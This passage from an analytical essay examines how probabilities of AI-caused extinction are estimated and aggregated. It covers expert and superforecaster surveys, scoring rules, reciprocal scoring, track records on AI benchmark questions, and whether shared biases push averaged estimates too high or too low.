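Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, thought that multiplying single estimates ignores how uncertain each one is. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), he searched for models that gave probabilities for every step to an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He then asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps. This version assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence and set no deadline, so its estimates should be higher than Carlsmith's.

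Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer is enough to make the product small. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher.

| How to summarise the 42 people's answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |
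| Ordinary average of the 5,000 results | 9.65% |
| Average answer for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk | 23.2% |

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives very low values more weight than an ordinary average does. A reader who calculated the ordinary average argued that it is the better guide to a fair bet. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only about 9%. A government that used 9% to decide how much to spend on prevention would spend too little.

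Bates answered that the spread of the results matters more than any average. He compared the problem to a house with a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a certain bad electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner should find out who wired it before deciding whether to sell. This is a good reason to study which steps are uncertain, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability for someone who has to decide before finding out. Bates doesn't consider 1.6% reassuring, and writes that he would think very hard about giving bone marrow to a stranger if it carried that chance of killing him.

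Bates's method also treats the steps as unrelated, and he acknowledges that it fails if they aren't. Someone who thinks it is easy to give an AI safe goals may also think it is easy to contain one that misbehaves. The simulation combines one person's answer on goals with another's on containment, which creates views of the future that perhaps nobody holds. Another million repetitions would still only recombine the guesses of 42 people.

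### Which premises the replies attack

The Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor disputes their premise that judgement is of little use without past cases or a model. The reply cites James Acton's work on the risk of nuclear escalation. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, though there have been several close calls. Acton compares forecasting their use today to predicting a modern American presidential election from only those held before the electoral reform of 1804. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because forecasters have to ask which events would make escalation more likely.

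The product manager applies this to AI with an example. One person puts the extinction probability at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would be more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack cut off America's electricity for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the 10% estimate only to 10.2%. By comparing these numbers, the two can discover that they disagree about the next few years as well as about extinction.

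The example supports the product manager's case in a way the reply doesn't mention, because the first person's numbers are inconsistent. Her present estimate should be the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, as it was for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000, so her present estimate should be at least that, which is ten times her figure of one in a million. If she had only called the risk "negligible", nobody could have found the mistake. Correcting it would make her numbers consistent, but they might still be far from the truth.

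The reply also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, newspapers and politicians gave conflicting verbal assessments. This is good evidence that a single updated number can be more useful than many conflicting opinions. However, the forecasters could learn from each day's news, and they soon found out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind, so the example doesn't show that anyone can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI.

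Alexander mostly defends the idea that one-off events can have probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. He points out that a space expert might call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050, and say the same of the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Andromeda would require new physics. Percentages can express the difference. He also argues that a probability needn't indicate how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin if you don't know which side it favours. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a number can ask its author.

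Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction estimates have little evidence behind them, and that reasonable people disagree about the estimates too widely for them to inform policy. They refer to work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two equal probabilities can call for different policies if one has a sounder basis.

Some of Alexander's other points do challenge their premises. He says a 17% probability from Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, for an event such as a president's impeachment is worth money to an oil trader, even one who never learns how the team reached it. That counts against the premise that judgement needs a visible basis, but the point depends on the team's record with similar questions. He also compares a probability given by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio with the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. Both direct the listener to people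 who have arguments, though neither is itself an argument. The comparison works for Bengio, who has published his reasons, but less well for the ESPAI median, because many of the respondents had hardly thought about the subject.

Alexander writes that someone with no knowledge should give a 50% chance that AI is capable of destroying the world. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as proof that they know something relevant. His starting point is doubtful, because someone who divides the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither could just as well start with a third for each. He is right that people know something, and this weakens any claim that past cases are worthless, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 0.4% and 10%.

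Bayesians treat all probabilities as subjective and expect people to revise them as evidence comes in. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". The Bayesian objection is that someone who declines to state a number still has a belief and acts on it. Suppose a policy is worthwhile only if the extinction probability is above 2%. A government that rejects the policy because the danger seems too remote is behaving as if the probability were below 2%, even if nobody has stated a number. Carlsmith likewise writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts.

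Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. They don't need an exact probability for their claim, but they do need to judge whether the danger is greater with restrictions or without them. They have no more past cases or tested theory for that comparison than the forecasters they criticise.

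The objection undermines the idea that a government can avoid betting on AI risk by ignoring the estimates, but it doesn't give a sceptic a reason to accept anyone's number. If you had to bet on a race between horses you had never heard of, you would settle on some odds, and a Bayesian could fairly call them your probabilities, but another person at the track would have no reason to bet at those odds.

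## Whether a track record can show whom to believe

A forecaster's track record could give a sceptic reason to accept her probability without knowing how she reached it. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such records are valuable for forecasts of geopolitical events, but not for forecasts of AI extinction. They imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and who announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her success with elections would be no reason to believe her about aliens.

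The comparison is a little unfair to superforecasters. Unlike an alien landing, the danger from AI depends partly on how governments, companies and armies behave, and superforecasters have a good record on such questions. That record is some evidence that their judgement about AI is sound. The strength of this evidence depends on which mistakes a scoring system can detect, and on how each group has done on AI questions that have already been resolved.

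### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. For the same 10% forecast, she scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the event happens and ln 0.9 = −0.11 if it doesn't.

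Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 10% and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 20% to sound more worried would raise it to 0.1, and saying 5% to sound calmer would raise it to 0.0925.

The two rules differ most when a forecaster rules out an event that then happens. Her Brier score for that question is 1, which she can make up for elsewhere, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. A forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average of her range, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote, although they infer from the infinite penalty that she should protect herself by choosing a number near the top. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her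 best answer is 5.05%. That may be higher than her typical guess, but it is the correct overall chance given what she believes. The penalty probably has little influence on forecasts for 2100, because nobody will be able to score them for decades.

### Why rare events hardly affect a record

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that her record is no reason to prefer her estimate. She may be slightly better on everyday questions and still vastly overestimate the probability of rare disasters, because such mistakes hardly affect her average score.

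Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. They find that each would have to forecast about a hundred million events before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

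Let ε be the lowest probability that G ever reports, here 0.01. The calculation has three steps:

1. **F's average advantage.** The forecasts differ only for events whose true probability *p* is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. For one of these, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all events, that comes to ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. With the logarithmic score, the average is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.
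2. **The effect of luck.** Even a perfect forecaster's score varies from one event to the next, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1. Over *N* events, luck therefore shifts an average score by roughly √(0.1/*N*).
3. **The number of events.** F's advantage becomes visible only when it is larger than the effect of luck. Since that effect shrinks with √*N*, the number of events has to grow with the inverse square of the advantage. An advantage proportional to ε² requires about 1/ε⁴ events, which is 10⁸. An advantage proportional to ε³ requires about 1/ε⁶, which is 10¹².

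These rough figures leave out the constants. With the constants included, the logarithmic score would require about two billion events and the Brier score about two trillion.

But the numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the tiny difference on rare ones. If they forecast the same events, they would get identical scores on everything above 1%, and that luck would cancel out. By the same method, about 100,000 shared events would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would have a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". An organiser could detect it by giving everyone the same thousand rare events, though that is far more than the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

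### Fifty-nine events that don't happen

The researchers' 5% and 10% are much larger than the probabilities that cause this difficulty. An evaluator can also check a person's forecasts of disasters separately from her forecasts of elections. Suppose there were many independent events comparable to extinction through AI, all with a true probability close to zero, and a forecaster gave each of them 5%. If she were right, the chance that none of 59 such events happened would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if none of the 59 happened, we could reasonably stop trusting her forecasts of such events.

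| Probability given to each event | Non-occurrences in a row needed to discredit it |
|---|---|
| 10% (researchers, 2024) | 29 |
| 5% (researchers, 2023) | 59 |
| 3% (AI experts in the XPT) | 99 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in the XPT) | 787 |

The logarithmic score would show the problem clearly. She loses 0.051 points for each event that doesn't happen, so after 59 of them she is three points behind a rival who gave almost no chance to any of the events. That means the results were about 20 times as likely on the rival's forecasts as on hers. With the Brier score, she loses only about 0.15 points in total, less than the 0.36 that anyone loses by giving a 40% chance to a single event that happens.

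For estimates around 5%, the main obstacle is the lack of comparable events. Nobody has forecast a 5% chance of human extinction from each of 59 independent technologies. Forecasts about 59 different AI models wouldn't be independent, because the same discovery could make all of the models safe or all of them dangerous. The number of cases needed becomes a serious problem for much smaller estimates. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through AI by 2030 was one in a million, and showing that such an estimate was too high would take about three million cases in which the predicted event didn't happen.

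### What the superforecasters' record covers

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to critics who had called the research a "masquerade", Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the organisers wanted questions about events that would resolve soon and that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, such as the fall of the Assad government in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including competing research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

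A record of forecasting events with at least a 10% chance doesn't show how well someone can distinguish 3% from 0.38%. Tetlock and colleagues concede there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to approach zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested the methods on tail risks when they wrote, and they say neither they nor their critics know where the benefit ends.

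They also compare how many false alarms two kinds of forecaster would raise, using hypothetical curves based on earlier tournament results. To warn of half the events that happen, superforecasters would raise false alarms for 16% of the events that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To warn of 99% of the events that happen, those false alarm rates would rise to 90% and 96%. A government that can't risk missing a single catastrophe would therefore gain little from the better forecasters, even if their skill carried over in full.

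Researchers who run such tournaments are cautious about extinction forecasts too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. He also thought policymakers would find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online. He contrasted this with a retail sales index he helps produce at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where staff can explain exactly which data and model it comes from. A good record alone would therefore not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation.

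### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring allows organisers to reward a forecast for 2100 without waiting until then. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is.

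This could easily reward people for all making no effort. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Each can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write 0, they win, and nobody has a reason to change. But suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that someone in the group does. If they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, the best way to match hers is to do the work themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a "Schelling point", an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

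Karger and colleagues also model the incentive mathematically. Each forecaster gets a private estimate that is correct on average but contains some random error, which she can reduce with more effort. Since she has no other information, her estimate is her best guess of both the truth and the other forecasters' average, so she does best by reporting it. The model assumes that the errors are independent and average out. If all the estimates were ten times too high for the same reason, forecasters would still do best by reporting them, and the organisers would reward those wrong estimates.

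To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups and gave five people in each group a $100 prize. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to those whose answers were closest to a superforecaster panel's. In the control group, the researchers chose the winners at random.

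The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but still better than no incentive. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can produce good forecasts when people can find useful evidence, such as recent prices and case counts, but it doesn't show what happens when there is little evidence to find.

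A second study used questions closer to those that reciprocal scoring is meant for. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams worked independently, and their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median of their pooled forecasts of deaths without any new policy was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. The forecasters did give a one-in-four chance that deaths in 2020 would exceed a level close to the actual toll. Still, two teams can agree closely about which policies work best while their members badly underestimate the number of deaths. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards admitted that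 they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference averaged only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring works in settings like these, but not that it makes extinction forecasts trustworthy. They say the defence of the method relies on the assumptions that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other. If there is little useful evidence about AI extinction, more effort may not help. Because the XPT's medians are now public, a participant in a future tournament could also start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust slightly for recent news. The estimates might then move closer together even though nobody had learned anything about the risk.

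In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for existential risks. They concede that it might provide only modest information, and only for planning one to five years ahead, but they think that would be enough to save a great many lives in expectation. In their 2025 paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

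### Whether building AI helps to predict its effects

In his earlier work, Tetlock found that political experts were poorly calibrated, and in the later tournaments talented generalists did much better. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this research that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. They conclude that anyone who trusts the XPT's estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'.

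That is a broad lesson to draw from tournaments about politics. Karger described the same research more cautiously to Rodriguez and Harris, saying that ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts' or perhaps more accurate in some domains. In 2025, a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the XPT provided a direct comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were nearly equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two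 simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Technical knowledge helps with only some predictions. An engineer who designs car batteries can probably predict the range of electric cars in ten years better than most people. But she has no special insight into how many people will die on the roads in 2050, because that depends on drivers, speed limits and hospitals. A machine learning researcher is similarly well placed to judge which abilities AI systems will soon acquire and why a training method might fail. But training neural networks doesn't teach a researcher whether a government would shut down a profitable system after an accident.

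Superforecasters were more sceptical than Carlsmith only about the later steps in his chain, in which AI agents cause enormous damage and people fail to stop them. Technical expertise helps most with the early steps, which concern whether people can build such agents and make them safe. It is also relevant to the later steps, since stopping a dangerous system is partly a technical problem, but most machine learning researchers don't work on that problem.

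### How both groups did on questions about AI

In 2022 the XPT's median forecasters considerably underestimated the progress of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
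| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had thought this very unlikely, so their Brier scores on the question are close, at 0.84 and 0.95 respectively. Their logarithmic scores, −2.45 and −3.77, differ more because the experts had given the result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

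The four questions aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models would help with mathematics, academic questions and long texts at once. If we count the four results as a single surprise, the outcomes were only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent.

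This record also shows a weakness of reciprocal scoring. Suppose the organisers had rewarded superforecasters for predicting the group's median forecast on the gold-medal question. A superforecaster who privately thought a gold medal had a 50% chance, but knew that her colleagues disagreed, would have scored best by answering about 2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about new technology, which would have made them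 look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

Later surveys suggest that experts' forecasts of AI's abilities are still too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, compared with three that earlier models had solved between them.

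The panel's forecasts for METR's time-horizon test soon looked low as well. In this test, METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected about 3.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

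The researchers surveyed in the ESPAI have also twice moved their median date for machines that outperform people at every task earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. But well-informed forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so two large revisions in the same direction suggest that the first date was too late.

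Some forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier survey were about right, as a group, on AI benchmarks in 2025. They misjudged how society would respond, though, underestimating AI companies' revenue growth and overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI.

### Why good capability forecasts don't settle the extinction question

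The Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved XPT questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The XPT's accuracy results are therefore not evidence that better forecasters give higher or lower extinction probabilities, or that people who were too sceptical about AI's abilities are also too sceptical about its dangers. The results also don't prove that short-term skill is irrelevant to long-term judgement, because there were only 38 questions, many were not about AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy.

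The AI questions that have resolved also measured progress rather than harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters prefer narrow questions because their answers are easy to agree on. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because a system can pass an exam without being able to do a job. Passing an exam is much weaker evidence that a system could endanger humanity.

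The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI but still thought extinction this century was very unlikely. If AI surpassed people at nearly all economically relevant work tomorrow, the sceptics would have been right about its eventual abilities, and the dispute about the danger would remain.

Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast for when an AI system would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. They have also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 more than experts have. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to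 8.06. Even so, superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (69.8% compared with 57.5%).

The panel's experts gave a much higher probability of an AI catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress than when they assumed slow progress, so someone who shares their views has reason to raise her estimate if progress is faster. How far she should raise it depends on how dangerous she thinks capable systems are, and benchmark forecasts don't test that belief.

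A better test would be forecasts of actual harm, such as whether AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people by a certain date. Forecasters would lose credibility if they repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen or dismissed ones that did. More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. But many of those questions are again about AI progress. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. His answer will show which group better understood the pace of AI, but not whether people can keep such a system under control.

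## What thousands of uncertain guesses are worth together

If policymakers can't tell from track records whom to believe, averaging everyone's answers may not help either. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to hope that the mistakes would cancel out, because most forecasters might share the same biases and none has a sound basis for a forecast.

### When mistakes cancel out

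Suppose a shopkeeper asks customers to guess how many sweets are in a jar. Some guess too high and others too low, so the average of a hundred guesses is usually closer than a typical guess. But if the jar has a hidden thick glass base, everyone overestimates the room for sweets. The shopkeeper could ask a thousand more customers and the average would still be too high.

Treat each guess as the correct value plus an error. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* guesses is then

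*b*² + *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Here *b* is the bias that everyone shares, like the effect of the glass base. *σ* is the standard deviation of individual errors around that bias, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Researchers who read the same papers and hear the same talks probably make positively correlated errors.

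The variance of a sum of *n* errors contains *n* terms of *σ*², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *ρσ*², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing this variance by *n*² gives the part of the formula with the square brackets, and adding the squared bias completes it.

Adding respondents shrinks only the term (1 − *ρ*)/*n*. If *ρ* is 0.3, the expression in square brackets is 1 for a single person, 0.323 for 30 people and 0.3005 for 1,489, the number who answered the ESPAI's extinction questions in 2024. Going from one person to 30 removes about two-thirds of the one-person variance, and adding the other 1,459 removes only about another 2% of it. Thirty such researchers reduce the variance as much as about 3.1 independent ones would, and 1,489 reduce it as much as about 3.3.

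Nobody has measured *ρ* for extinction estimates, so 0.3 is only an illustration. An analyst would need many similar questions with known answers to measure it. The spread of the answers can't reveal it either, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together. In 2023 the standard deviation for the general question was 23 percentage points. If the spread was the same in 2024 and *b* is zero, the typical error of the mean, in percentage points, would be:

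| Number of answers | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Correlated errors (*ρ* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 27.5 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| 1,489 | 0.6 | 15.1 |

An error of 15 points is nearly as large as the 2024 mean of 18.2%. The standard error of the survey's mean covers only the kind of error in the middle column, so it can be small even when the mean is far from the truth.

Asking different kinds of people helps more than asking more people of the same kind. Adding 30 forecasters to 30 researchers would lower the expression in brackets to 0.16, about half its value for 1,489 researchers, if the forecasters' errors were just as large as the researchers' but unrelated to them. Superforecasters are an obvious choice, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, so its errors may resemble those of researchers who worry about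 AI.

Averaging the guesses always does at least as well, measured by squared error, as picking one respondent at random would on average. This is because the average squared error of the individual guesses equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The researchers' answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, so their root-mean-square error must be at least 23 points, whatever the true figure is. In AI Impacts' account of the survey's weaknesses, Grace likewise writes that answers this varied must each be fairly inaccurate on average, though this doesn't show whether the group's combined judgement is good.

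She also argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes a policy decision. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the algebra, which compares the researchers' mean guess only with their individual guesses.

### Why researchers might all guess too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that *b* is positive. They argue that the belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, and that colleagues then reinforce it. Someone who thinks a technology is immensely powerful can rationally see a serious chance that its effects will be terrible. They also think that stating a high extinction probability has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal identity and commitment to the cause. They expect a similar selection among forecasters, since worry about AI may lead someone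 to take up forecasting.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *existential risk from ai survey results*, raises two more possibilities about a survey of people who work on AI risk. Respondents who had followed the forum's debates might have started from numbers they had seen there, or wanted to agree with a survey author known to be worried.

Some of these explanations fit the ESPAI poorly. A researcher who fills in an emailed questionnaire has no audience to impress, and only about a tenth of respondents took a particular interest in the subject. The argument that people enter the field because they believe in AI's power is more relevant, and some evidence supports part of it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey of people who had recently posted AI papers online. About half (51%) agreed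 that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

Researchers who believe more strongly in AI's power are also more likely to fear catastrophe. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which suggests that the same belief makes some people afraid and others eager. The link between belief and fear doesn't prove bias either, because if AGI is coming, the people who expect it have better reason to worry than their colleagues do.

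O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

### Why they might all guess too low

Researchers whose salaries, grants and reputations depend on AI have an interest in believing it is safe. Most people would also find it hard to accept that their work might help kill everyone, and those who do accept it may leave the field.

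Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He says he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, public statements understate how worried insiders are. Researchers have less reason to soften their answers to a questionnaire, but they may still play down the danger in their own minds.

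O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Only about 18 of the 111 worked in industry, and their average differed from the academics' by about one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance.

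When AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia in 2023, both groups gave medians of at least 5%. If company salaries made industry researchers play down the danger, the effect wasn't strong enough to bring their median below 5%. But this comparison can't reveal a bias that both groups share. University researchers also need AI to have a good reputation, and if that made both groups guess too low, their answers would still match.

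Financial incentives can also push the estimates up, because a company may benefit if investors think it is building something powerful enough to be dangerous. SMARTmania reports that when marketing came up in Palisade Research's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

AI researchers are more optimistic about the technology than the public is. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% in an earlier poll of the British public. Portfolio cites a similar gap in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, where 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Researchers' bias towards optimism could explain this gap, but so could their greater knowledge of what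 AI can do for people. The available evidence doesn't show whether *b* is positive or negative.

### Who has to answer for the bias

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive, but they leave them out mainly because of how the estimates are used. People cite high estimates to justify restricting freedom, so they think anyone who wants restrictions has to answer concerns that the estimates are too high. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people used them to argue for restrictive policies.

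This is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but a poor one for estimating the size of a risk. Even in a criminal court, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof, the jury hears evidence from both sides before reaching a verdict. Suppose selection has made the researchers' 10% estimate five times too high, while career interest and wishful thinking have made it four times too low. These errors nearly cancel, and the correct figure would be 8%. A critic who corrected only for selection would arrive at 2%, which is further from the correct figure than the original 10%.

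The omission barely affects their main claim, since an estimate whose bias is unknown in size and direction is unreliable anyway. It does weaken their suggestion that the estimates are inflated, which depends on how the upward and downward biases compare. The rule is also less one-sided than they suggest, because a developer can ask why it should give up a profitable product over a 10% estimate, and the people who would bear the risk can ask why they should accept that risk on the basis of a 0.38% estimate.

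### What the answers show if the number is wrong

Grace's defense of the survey doesn't depend on its forecasts being accurate. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which she thinks makes a case for serious investigation. People have often assumed that nobody in the field worries, she writes, and if that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports her view that the exact percentage is much less informative than the fact that researchers generally believe the risk is more than minuscule.

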